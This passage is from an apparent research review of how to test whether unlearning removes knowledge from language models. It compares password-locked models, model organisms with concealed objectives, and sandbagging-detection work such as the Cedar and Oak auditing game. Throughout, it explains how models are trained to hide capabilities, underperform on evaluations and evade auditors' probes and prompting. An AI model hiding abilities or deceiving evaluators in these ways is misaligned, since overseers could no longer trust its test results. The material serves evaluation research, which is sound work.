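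$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}$$

Most cells had 20 candidates and the rest had 16. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 400 or 320.

| Probes, with 4 targets | Possible arrangements | Smallest p-value | Can it reject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 0.0143 | No |
| 7 | 330 | 0.0030 | Only with 16 candidates |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 16 | 4,845 | 0.0002 | Yes |

With four probes, the screen would also have accepted the model that kept the capability if it had been one of the 20 candidates. Including one such model would have exposed the fault. With 16 probes, 238 candidates reached the smallest possible p-value, which means all four targets ranked below all 16 probes.

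The shortage came from both the number of candidates and the number of probes. An evaluator judging only one model needs 20 arrangements, so four probes would be enough. Adding probes is still the easiest remedy because the models aren't trained on them, while adding targets would change what the models learn.

Meeting the bound makes a rejection possible but doesn't make it likely. Among the 322 candidates that passed the 16-probe screen, the median gap between the targets and the probes was 1.93 nats, about twice the retraining noise. Only 28% could be shown to be within 0.93 nats of the level for facts never learned. Passing the screen is therefore weak evidence that a model matches a clean control.

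### When an evaluator can do without a reference

The screen's main attraction is that it needs no retrained reference, which nobody has for most real models. Yang and Yeung prove a theorem about when an evaluator can do without one. The evaluator aims to pick a candidate that is close to the reference and has forgotten at least as much. Under two assumptions, it can do so reliably if and only if it can work out the reference's loss on the target facts from what it can observe.

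The proof of the "only if" half considers two situations in which the evaluator's observations are identical. In one, the retained text gives no clue to the target facts. In the other, it lets a model infer them, so the reference predicts them fairly well. The right amount of forgetting therefore differs between the two situations, but the evaluator must pick the same candidate in both. The proof assumes that no candidate is adequate in both, so the evaluator is wrong in at least one.

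For the other half, if the evaluator can work out the reference's loss, it discards every candidate that has forgotten less than the reference and picks the remaining one with the smallest round-trip change. The second assumption is that this candidate is close to the reference. This assumption is strong, and much of the theorem's practical value depends on it.

When the facts are random and invented, the loss on the probes estimates the reference's unknown loss on the targets, because a model that never learned a target should have about the same loss on it as on any other invented fact.

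This link fails on TOFU because, as noted earlier, the retrained reference predicts answers about the unseen authors far better than answers to new questions. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports the same problem in generated answers. A model trained without the target authors often answered questions about them correctly, including some whose answers seem hard to guess. When Yang and Yeung ran their screen on TOFU, it rejected all 16 candidates with each of three seeds. There were 40 targets and 40 probes, so the counting bound didn't prevent candidates from passing. The screen required candidates to perform worse on the targets than even a model with no exposure to them.

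The choice of probes may be part of the problem. If a model predicts TOFU's answers well because it has learned their style, it should also do well on answers in that style about new fictional authors. *OpenUnlearning* generated such authors for its membership-inference tests, using TOFU's original prompts and the same version of GPT-4. Probes like these might bring the two losses much closer together and make the screen usable on TOFU. They would not help where the retained text contains clues to a particular target, such as a home town that reveals a novelist's nationality.

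Yang and Yeung also give a way to tell which situation an evaluator is in. They put the retained evidence for a target fact in the base model's prompt, measure the model's loss on the fact, and subtract the knowing model's loss. A large difference means the evidence doesn't reveal the fact. In an experiment where they varied how easily models could infer the facts, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference between the reference and the knowing model. The method requires knowing which retained text bears on which fact, which is easy for four invented facts but hard for a pretraining corpus.

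### The two designs as mutation tests

| | *OpenUnlearning* | Yang and Yeung |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Training format, learning rate, training length | Routing, output suppression, damaged word representations, blending |
| Clean controls | 30 models with three kinds of training text | One matched reference per cell, with repeats in five cells |
| Score | AUC for each metric | Number caught by a fixed rule, for each operator |
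| Evidence that mutants know the facts | Exposure in training | Intact knowing model inside the routed and suppressed models |
| Scale | One base model, 400 questions | Nine base models, four target facts in each cell |

Yang and Yeung's study is closer to mutation testing because it deliberately makes models conceal knowledge, fixes the verdict in advance and counts the misses. Excluding the openly knowing models, the screen's mutation score is 78% for routing and 38% for suppression. *OpenUnlearning* has better clean controls because its models that lack the facts were trained in varied ways, which tests whether a metric can handle ordinary differences among them. Yang and Yeung's screen accepted 44 reference models, but these were all trained in the same way, so they did not provide that test.

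Neither study explicitly separates out equivalent mutants. In *OpenUnlearning*, the doubtful cases are models that may have learned too little. In Yang and Yeung's panel, they are the ten routed models that the screen accepted, which would be equivalent if no prompt could bypass the switch. That seems unlikely, because the switch responds only to the exact sequence of tokens in a target's name. A misspelling or a description might well reach the model that retains the knowledge, so it is right to count these ten as misses.

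Both studies also provide less independent evidence than their numbers of models suggest. Catching the knowing model in all 45 cells puts the lower confidence bound on sensitivity at 94% if the cells are independent, but at 72% if only the nine base models count as separate evidence. Yang and Yeung make the same adjustment for another of their results. *OpenUnlearning* uses one base model for all 60 of its models, so it cannot show whether its ranking of metrics holds elsewhere, and the image-and-text version suggests it may not.

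The designs could easily be combined by running *OpenUnlearning*'s metrics and the score from Lee and colleagues on the routed and suppressed models. Activation patching should easily detect output suppression, because the subtraction comes after the last layer and leaves the activations unchanged. It would probably miss a router, because the activations for every target question would come from a model that never learned the answer.

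## Comparison with password-locked models and other model organisms

*OpenUnlearning* and Yang and Yeung trained their own test models, but safety researchers have built many others with planted properties, called model organisms. Some hide an ability, and others hide a habit, such as favouring one country's interests. Many are public, so an evaluator could save a lot of work by reusing them as mutants. Whether a model is suitable depends on what its builders planted and how they checked it.

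### How a password lock works

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, wanted to know when fine-tuning brings out an ability that a model doesn't show when prompted. Few natural examples are known, so they made their own. A locked model learns to imitate a weak model on ordinary prompts and a strong model on prompts that contain a password:

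$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \cup \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\ y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ are the two models that supply the answers. For programming, the strong model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with extra training on GPT-4's solutions. The weak model was Pythia-1B, first trained to imitate the strong model so that it would at least attempt each problem. The other main tasks were competition mathematics, MMLU's multiple-choice questions, and explaining what is wrong with faulty code.

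Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

### What fine-tuning recovered

The experiments on password-locked models tested whether demonstrations could restore each model's hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the recovery is convincing evidence that the ability already existed, even without a clean control. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one-letter answers contain little information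 and are easy to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own scores with the password. On the code explanations, even using reference answers as demonstrations left a large gap. Reinforcement learning had made the strong model better than the reference answers on this task, and using its own answers as demonstrations nearly closed the gap.

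Training on demonstrations from one area often unlocked the model's capabilities in others. Training on one branch of mathematics recovered performance in the other branches, although results on MMLU varied by subject. Capabilities also carried over when each area had its own password, but those locks were worse to begin with, since the models performed better without the password and worse with it. Training on subjects outside the locked set was not very effective.

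Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where people can grade answers but can't write good demonstrations. In each of 50 rounds, the model attempted 640 problems and then trained on the 64 best attempts. This recovered most of the ability to program and to explain faulty code, but worked much less well on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B produced too few correct answers to reward. When the lock made the model output random tokens, reinforcement learning failed completely. A removal evaluation that relied on reinforcement learning would therefore miss a mutant whose visible answers are all wrong.

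One sanity check on the password-locked models is useful for removal evaluations. Fine-tuning the locked models on the weak model's own answers, which contain nothing better than weak performance, still raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks. Further training can apparently weaken a lock even when the training data doesn't teach the hidden ability.

In a toy task, small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, though the amount was still small. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that they made no special effort to make their models resist jailbreaks, so the models are poor tests of prompting methods. They also warn that models that come to hide capabilities naturally may do so quite differently.

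### Locks built in other ways

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different lock. It adapts circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal activations on chosen inputs, to disrupt them when the password is missing. On a programming task, this lock resisted prompting but not fine-tuning.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested both kinds of lock again. These are the accuracies they recovered from versions built on a Mistral base model:

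| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 55.2% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| Niyigaba and colleagues' own method | 52.3% | 57.1% |

Worked examples recovered the hidden capability from the password-locked model but not from the circuit-broken one, while full fine-tuning did the reverse. The paper's method trains only a few attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. It picks the heads whose coordination with related heads weakens most when the model underperforms.

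The fine-tuning result on the password-locked model is unreliable because its standard deviation across five runs was 17 points. The method also normally uses few demonstrations, but Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds to unlock multiple-choice answers. The starting model mattered too. On a circuit-broken model built from Mistral's instruction-tuned version, supplying the first words of the response gave only 25.4%, and no method exceeded 40%.

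In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) set out to make a model that is much harder to unlock. The model looks for security flaws in code and withholds the ones a weaker model would miss. The researchers first trained it on examples of selective withholding, then to withstand repeated questioning. Finally, they simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the model would still withhold the flaws afterwards.

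For comparison, a password-locked model built for the same task reported 0.7% of the hard flaws with an ordinary prompt. Ten rounds of questioning by the weaker model raised this to 39.2%. Separately, 64 steps of fine-tuning on unrelated conversations raised it to 31.4%. The same fine-tuning reduced the unlocked base model's score from 71.2% to 32.0%, so the lock had almost no remaining effect. Unrelated training had a weak effect in the earlier experiments, although the models and tasks were different.

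The new model reported none of the hard flaws under any prompting method and 3.3% of them after 64 steps of fine-tuning. After 512 steps, it stopped withholding and reported 40%. An evaluator with a budget of 64 steps would probably have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

Finke and colleagues had no password to prove that the model still had the ability, so they checked whether the flaw missing from its answer appeared in its hidden reasoning. The flaw appeared there about as often as in the base model's reasoning. This is a good way to confirm that a model without a password keeps a capability, as long as the evaluation being tested has no access to the reasoning.

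### Auditing for planted dispositions

Alignment audits look for a disposition, something a model tends to do. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue high scores from the automated graders used in training, then trained it to conceal this objective. They asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three succeeded.

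Human teams can't repeat a game after learning the answer, which is one reason AuditBench, the set of 56 models described earlier, uses an automated investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that behaved that way. They then provoked the trained models into confessing and rewrote those replies to remove the admissions. One form of concealment training used only the rewritten replies, while the stronger form also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

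The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. At the end of each run, the investigator made ten guesses about the behaviour.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches with the first words of the reply supplied | 51.6% |
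| Summaries from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

A helper model wrote the batches of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, it never tried the technique. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those faults.

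The successful tools gained most on models trained on documents. A tool that asks such a model to continue raw text mimics its training, so it may partly be detecting how the behaviour was planted. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* supports this suspicion. It reports that 15.2% of 18,584 completions from smaller AuditBench models trained on documents mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, even though no system prompt had named them. Judging from a sample, about 41% of these mentions were unrelated to the prompt. A commenter reported that a tool designed to find such leaks identified the behaviours in 73% of cases on average, a higher rate than any tool in the table.

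Arcadia Alignment also found that one model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. The AuditBench team replied that they had deliberately trained these smaller models without reasoning, and that their main results came from the Llama versions. That is a fair answer about the format, but it doesn't explain the leaks.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use a method close to relearning. They fine-tune a small random share of a model's trainable weights on blatant examples of a behaviour and compare how readily the model and a control adopt it. The comparison can't distinguish the two models if so many weights can change that both learn the behaviour, or so few that neither does.

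Kane and colleagues made five models that misbehave only when the system prompt implies that nobody will review the answer, and paired each with a control that always behaves well. Ten prompting attacks drew out the behaviour equally often from the models and their controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished the model from its control in all five pairs. However, the controls had about half as many training examples, so the pairs differed in more than the hidden behaviour. They did not estimate how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

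### The designs side by side

| Study | What it tests | What the builders planted | Clean controls | Result | Evidence that the property is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Fine-tuning methods | Capabilities | None | Accuracy recovered | Accuracy with the password |
| *The Elicitation Game* locks, tested by Niyigaba and colleagues | Elicitation methods | Capabilities | None | Accuracy recovered | A password exists |
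| Marks and colleagues | Human teams | One disposition | None | 3 of 4 teams | Rate of the behaviour |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An investigator's tools | 14 dispositions | Untrained model, for behaviour rates | Success rate per tool | Rate of the behaviour |
| Kane and colleagues | One fine-tuning method | Dispositions | Paired or untrained models | Learning curves | Comparison with controls |
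| Finke and colleagues | How well models withhold | Selective withholding | Weaker model, for comparison | Flaws reported per method | Hidden reasoning |
| Mutation test of a removal evaluation | A fixed evaluation | Capabilities | Models that never learned them | Mutation score and specificity | Key, training records or separate test |

The success rates in the table are not all averages over the same thing. Marks and colleagues gave the same model to four teams, so the three successes are not equivalent to a mutation score of 75%, which would require varying the models. Even as an estimate of how often teams succeed, the rate has a 95% Wilson interval of 30% to 95%, and it does not measure how often they would find a different objective. AuditBench varies the models, so it is much closer to mutation testing. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one team are too few to estimate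 detection rates for their sandbagging game.

AuditBench's success rates cover only models with a planted behaviour, and the investigator knows there is one to find. An investigator who lists ten common faults might include flattery whatever the model does, and so be right about a flattering model by luck. Scoring each list of guesses against the behaviours of other AuditBench models would be an easy way to measure how often this happens. If the guesses about a model that defends furniture often include flattery, some of the successes on the flattering model are luck.

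Dispositions also need a different kind of clean control than removed capabilities do. A Llama model that wasn't trained to flatter can still write flattery, but does so less often. A control for a removed capability must be unable to do the task, however hard anyone tries to elicit it. An audit's success at distinguishing a flattering model from an ordinary one is therefore little evidence that it can distinguish a model that hides its chemistry knowledge from one that never had any.

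Kane and colleagues came closest to checking for equivalent mutants. Before using 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, they preregistered two conditions. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the untrained model had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed, and those that failed included the models meant to flatter users, defer to them and favour Russia.

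A model can fail these conditions and still differ substantially from the control. For example, a model that misbehaves on 40% of prompts would fail even if the control never misbehaves. The fine-tuning method worked on all seven models that passed, but excluding the other six may have made it look better than it is.

### From organisms to a mutant suite

Anyone converting these models for a removal evaluation first has to decide what the evaluation should find. For the AuditBench models trained on documents, the target can be their knowledge of the thousands of invented facts about PRISM-4 in those documents. The models that learned the same behaviour from conversations were not trained on the documents, so they could serve as controls with a similar disposition. The builder would have to write questions about details that nobody could infer from the behaviour, such as the results of the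 fictional tests, and confirm that only the document-trained models can answer them.

The locking recipe is more widely useful than the existing locked models. Those models hide programming and mathematics, which they learned largely in pretraining, so a clean control would need a new pretraining run. With invented facts, the builder can use a model that knows the facts as $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ and a clean control that never saw them as $\pi_{\text{weak}}$. The mutant then learns to answer like the control when the password is absent. This should avoid the implausibly low probabilities of Kaleem's suppressed models if the builder samples the control's answers instead of always taking the most likely one.

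A comparison of ways to hide the target should use mutants that keep similar amounts of it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, show how to do this for dispositions. They trained 61 models with seven methods and adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a behaviour appeared at similar rates. Tools that read activations still found some versions far more easily than others. The behaviour was often harder to find in models that learned it during a rerun of normal post-training or by imitating another model. AuditBench did not match its models this way, so some of its differences between planting methods may come from how strongly the models show the behaviour.

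A builder also has to check a mutant for damage, which can make it easier or harder to catch. *Pando* (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of these models kept only 86% of their base model's conversation score. They retrained the models with a gentler method, and the more a model's general abilities improved, the better an investigator could recover its rule with the logit lens, a tool that shows which words an intermediate layer favours. An evaluation could therefore miss a damaged mutant that it would have caught if the mutant were undamaged. Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the model's weights with those of the base model to reduce damage, but this may also weaken the planted capability, so the builder has to measure that capability again.

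*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a trained behaviour. A model built to keep a known capability may therefore pass its check before such training but have no capability left for an evaluation to detect afterwards.

Most of these collections also lack models that have been through a real removal method. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) has a suitable design. It plants a behaviour, suppresses it with methods that include unlearning, and then trains the model on 6,000 examples of general reasoning to see whether the behaviour returns. If those examples don't demonstrate the behaviour, its return is good evidence that the model had retained some of it. The same procedure with planted facts would produce mutants much like real failures of unlearning, though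 their ground truth would be as uncertain as that of the models stopped early.

Finally, the evaluator has to fix the verdict rule and add many more clean controls. AuditBench has 56 models with something to find, so the handbook ratio of two clean specimens to each flawed one would require 112 clean models.

### The case for leaving the organisms as they are

Some researchers may reasonably prefer more variety to a single score. Across the two locks on the Mistral base models, five worked examples averaged 42.3% and full fine-tuning averaged 43.3%. These similar averages hide the fact that each method succeeds where the other fails, so an evaluator should use both.

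The reasons for a failure can also be more useful than its frequency. Sheshadri and colleagues learned from the transcripts that their investigator neglected good tools and misread good evidence, which a count of successes would not have shown. On one model, for example, Petri's summaries correctly described the hidden behaviour as enthusiasm that rose over the course of a conversation, but the investigator mistook it for excessive agreement with the user.

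A single failure can also be informative. *Pando* argues that a tool that can't find a simple, artificially planted rule is unlikely to manage the harder problem of auditing a real model. We may also learn more from a few new kinds of lock than from many copies of an old one. Publishing a score encourages developers to tune their methods to the mutants, which would be easy if the training data leaked.

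These are good arguments against a single overall number, but an evaluator can publish the results for each lock separately and still use a fixed verdict rule, check every organism and include clean controls.

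## Comparison with sandbagging-detection studies

Researchers build password-locked models mainly to study sandbagging, which van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues define as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. Sandbagging and failed unlearning look the same to an evaluator. In both cases, the model scores low on a test, such as one in biology, although it has the knowledge to do better. They can also have the same cause. Taylor and colleagues warn that developers who try to remove a dangerous capability with a shallow unlearning method could accidentally train the model to underperform.

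Strategic underperformance adapts to the test. *Propensities Please* (2026) asks a model data-analysis questions with and without a note warning that it has already answered ten questions correctly, and that models with more than ten right answers will have the capability removed. A system prompt also tells the model to underperform covertly on such tests. A lower score with the note is evidence of sandbagging. By contrast, knowledge left over from failed unlearning doesn't depend on what is at stake, so both scores should be about equally low, and the comparison would not detect it.

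Other ways of varying the situation have the same limit. A forum post, *Playing Dumb*, put biosecurity questions to models both as exam items and as casual queries. The accuracy of models that the author had instructed to sandbag differed by over 50% between the two. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models underperformed more when the prompt made them more aware of being tested, except in coding, where models wrote in their reasoning that they would sandbag but then produced correct code. An unlearned model has no plan to sandbag, so reading its reasoning for signs of intent won't help either, though the reasoning may still contain the facts that unlearning was meant to remove.

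A good sandbagging detector can therefore be a poor removal evaluation. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's internal activations encode an answer that the model doesn't give. The paper separates concealment, where a prompt or password restores the capability, from erasure, where only retraining does. Its readout detected concealed knowledge. For models unlearned with RMU and NPO, the readout fell to the level for facts the models had never learned, and the paper counts these cases as erasure.

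But light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge, as Łucki and colleagues showed for RMU and the paper acknowledges. If outsiders can download the weights, such a model still has a residual capability, and an evaluator who relied on the readout would pass it.

Finke and colleagues also distinguish hiding an ability on dangerous-capability tests from holding back effort on safety work such as code review. A removal evaluation is much closer to a dangerous-capability test, the kind of test Taylor and colleagues studied.

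### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, published their game in December 2025. A red team of three or four people built five models, some of which hid abilities, and chose the tasks. A blue team of similar size audited the models to work out which were underperforming and on which tasks. The blue team knew nothing about how the red team had trained the models and could not compare them with one another, but it could compare each with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker model it knew to be benign.

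After a 40-hour trial game with five simple models, the red team made five harder ones for the final game. The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, and could train the models only in the second. To win, they had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

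| Model | What it was | Probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid abilities on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid abilities on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the reference model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

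The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase they suspected every model except Cedar and wrote that it was the only one anyone should deploy. The probabilities they gave may overstate their confidence, since the rules rewarded numbers above 90%.

Cedar and Oak were password-locked, and Taylor and colleagues had verified their hidden abilities with the password rule described earlier. Such models underperform by trained reflex, without reasoning about when to do so. The paper places them somewhere between benign models whose abilities nobody has fully brought out and scheming models. This makes the game less realistic as a test of sandbagging but more like a removal evaluation, where the hidden knowledge doesn't respond to the auditor.

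### How each method did

Auditors could detect sandbagging in the trial game by reading transcripts, because one model made mistakes that looked deliberate, such as subtracting one from a variable for no reason. The red team then trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model, so that their mistakes were ones a weak model would make. The auditors found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but much that seemed suspicious in the benign models'. An automated reader flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% as suspiciously close to half. The auditors also suspected Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed. The reference model does the same, but they expected better from a model of Yew's apparent size.

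*White Box Control at UK AISI*, an earlier series of updates from the same institute, reports no overt signs of sandbagging in recent testing runs. This negative result from real tests is mildly reassuring, but Cedar also showed no overt signs of sandbagging.

Prompting misled the auditors more than anything else. They tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, and looked for unexpected gains. Cedar gained less than Yew or the reference model. Different benign models also responded to different prompts, so the reference model's gains were a poor guide to what was normal. Prompting succeeded only once, when an 8-point gain led the auditors to suspect Oak on the hacking challenges.

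Asking the models directly was no better, and *Did you lie?* (2026) helps to explain why. It asked several models from the game, and some ordinary models, yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the ordinary model from which the red team made Cedar and Oak, falsely confessed on 3 of 11 questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6 of 11. One of the 70B model's false confessions was that it had been trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations. Cedar was in fact trained to do this, but the same confession from Cedar would be almost no evidence of it, because the ordinary model confesses too.

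Probes did best in the first phase. The auditors trained a classifier to distinguish a model's activations when it played an honest character from those when it played a dishonest one, then ran it during the tasks. Scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for any other model, and later analysis found that they fell when Cedar received its password. However, double negatives also triggered the probe, causing false alarms on Baobab, and the probe failed completely on Oak for reasons nobody has explained. The auditors had checked each probe by telling the model to sandbag and seeing whether the score rose. They correctly discarded Oak's probe because of this check, but it didn't give them enough confidence to rely on Cedar's.

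Maple's false alarm came from a poor baseline. The auditors had compared its probe scores with those on a small set of harmless conversations, and the scores no longer looked high when Taylor and colleagues used a larger, more varied set. Probes may also need rebuilding for each kind of deception. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Natarajan and colleagues in which the probes varied from model to model and generalised poorly.

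In the second phase, the auditors fine-tuned every model except Yew, which they had no time to train. For each task they tried, they used one correct solution, written by a stronger model, to a problem the model being trained had struggled with. This single demonstration lifted Cedar above its score with the password every time. The auditors also ran out of time before training any model on the hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that Oak would have gained about 35 points there.

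Training on a different task was less dependable. Training Cedar on one solved science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on tasks where it hid nothing left its hacking score unchanged. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise either model's scores, although it had worked in some earlier studies.

### Adding noise to the weights

If a model's ability is intact and only a thin layer of training suppresses it, random damage might disrupt the suppression before it disrupts the ability. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, turned this idea into a detection method. They added random noise to the weights of sandbagging models and found that performance sometimes rose, whereas the performance of benign models tended to fall. Taylor and colleagues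 summarise the effect as an improvement ratio

$$\xi = \frac{\max_{\sigma} A(\sigma)}{A(0)}$$

where $A(\sigma)$ is the model's accuracy with noise of strength $\sigma$. A model that scores 30% without noise and at best 45% with it has a ratio of 1.5.

After the game, the researchers tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak. The ratio had typically been about 2 for models that were only instructed to sandbag. For Cedar and Oak, it averaged 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where the models hid abilities and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.018$), but the two distributions overlap heavily. If both are roughly normal, a random task from the first group has a higher ratio than one from the second only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

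The ratio also exceeds 1 partly because it uses the best of many noisy runs. An evaluator would have to run the same search on benign models for comparison, and the search takes a lot of compute on long tasks. Niyigaba and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also found that noise recovered less from their locked models than any other method they compared.

Noise, like quantization, may still be worth trying on unlearned models because it contains no information about the target. A gain well above that of a clean control would therefore be good evidence of leftover knowledge, but the absence of a gain would be very weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

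### Scores that are too low

Neuropsychologists can detect faked memory loss with a two-option test. People who can't remember the answers will guess and get about half right, so a score far below half indicates that someone knows the answers and is avoiding them. The same reasoning applies to tests with more options. On 100 four-option questions, a guesser gets 15 or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so a score of 15 would be strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

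*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for below-chance scores in small language models told to underperform and did not find them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B instead favoured particular answer positions, whatever the question. If the correct answers are evenly spread across four options, a model that always answers B gets about a quarter of the questions right. Its accuracy then looks like honest guessing, and the sandbagging is visible only in the pattern of letters it chooses.

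That pattern is a useful clue to sandbagging, although the paper notes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers. It is much more ambiguous for unlearning, because a method that damages a model can also leave it giving one answer to everything, as SCRUB probably did in the relearning experiment by Yong and colleagues. The below-chance test might work better on unlearned models than on sandbagging ones, because some unlearning methods make correct answers far less likely than they would be if the model simply lacked the knowledge, as happened in Kaleem's suppressed models. Even then, the score should be compared with that of a clean control rather than the theoretical chance level, since a model can favour certain answers without any knowledge of the subject.

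### The game as a mutation test

Cedar and Oak are mutants with a verified hidden ability, the benign models are controls, and the auditors' verdicts are the evaluation's results. Counting a model as flagged if the auditors gave it at least 90%, the results are:

| | Sandbagging models flagged | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final game, phase 1 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
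| Final game, phase 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The mutation score is 50% every time, while the false-alarm rate goes from 0% to 100% and then to 67%. Across the ten models from the trial game and the first phase, the auditors flagged two of four sandbagging models and three of six benign ones. Both rates are 50%, so on these figures a flag would not help a developer distinguish sandbagging models from benign ones.

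The figures are far too uncertain to support that conclusion, and Taylor and colleagues give the same warning about any detection rate from their game. The 95% interval is 15% to 85% for two detections out of four, and 19% to 81% for three false alarms out of six. The game also does not show that the auditors did worse than chance in the first phase, because someone who tossed a coin for each of the five models would get one or none right 19% of the time.

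The auditors also judged each task separately, and the paper counts a probability of 75% or more as a prediction of sandbagging. Excluding one borderline case, in which Cedar hid only 8 points, there were 20 combinations of model and task, and in four of them the model hid at least 10 points. In the first phase, the auditors found one of the four and raised 6 false alarms on the other 16. In the second phase, they found three and raised 4 false alarms. This looks like progress that the unchanged score of one model in two doesn't show, but all three detections in the second phase were on Cedar, so they amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

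The separate verdicts also make the success on Oak look less impressive. Oak was sandbagging only on the hacking challenges, but in the first phase the auditors were most suspicious of its results on the reasoning puzzles, at 92%, compared with 75% for the hacking challenges.

None of these counts measures how well a particular method works. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* presents the work as an evaluation of ten methods, but the verdicts came from people who weighed several kinds of conflicting evidence and ran short of time. A mutation test would set the method and the threshold beforehand and score each method separately.

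The game can establish that certain methods can fail. Cedar alone shows that clean transcripts and a poor response to prompting don't rule out a hidden ability.

### Restoring an ability is not detecting one

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers concentrate on restoring hidden performance, because training on one demonstration did this reliably while detection remained difficult. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be. They can train every model on a few good solutions and use the resulting score, without needing to know whether a rise comes from sandbagging or ordinary underperformance.

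A removal evaluator can't ignore why a score rises after training, because the question is whether the capability was still there. In the game, training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the auditors kept accusing it of sandbagging. The same kind of training raised the reference model's score on some of the reasoning puzzles by 10 points. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

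Even when a model was correctly accused of sandbagging, the gain from training was a poor measure of what it had hidden. Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, from 28% to 41%. Training would have raised it by about 35 points, to around 63%, which is above the 56% the original model scored before the red team modified it. At least some of that gain must have been new skill or better use of the tools. The training procedure also kept whichever epoch gave the largest gain, which inflates the result for every model.

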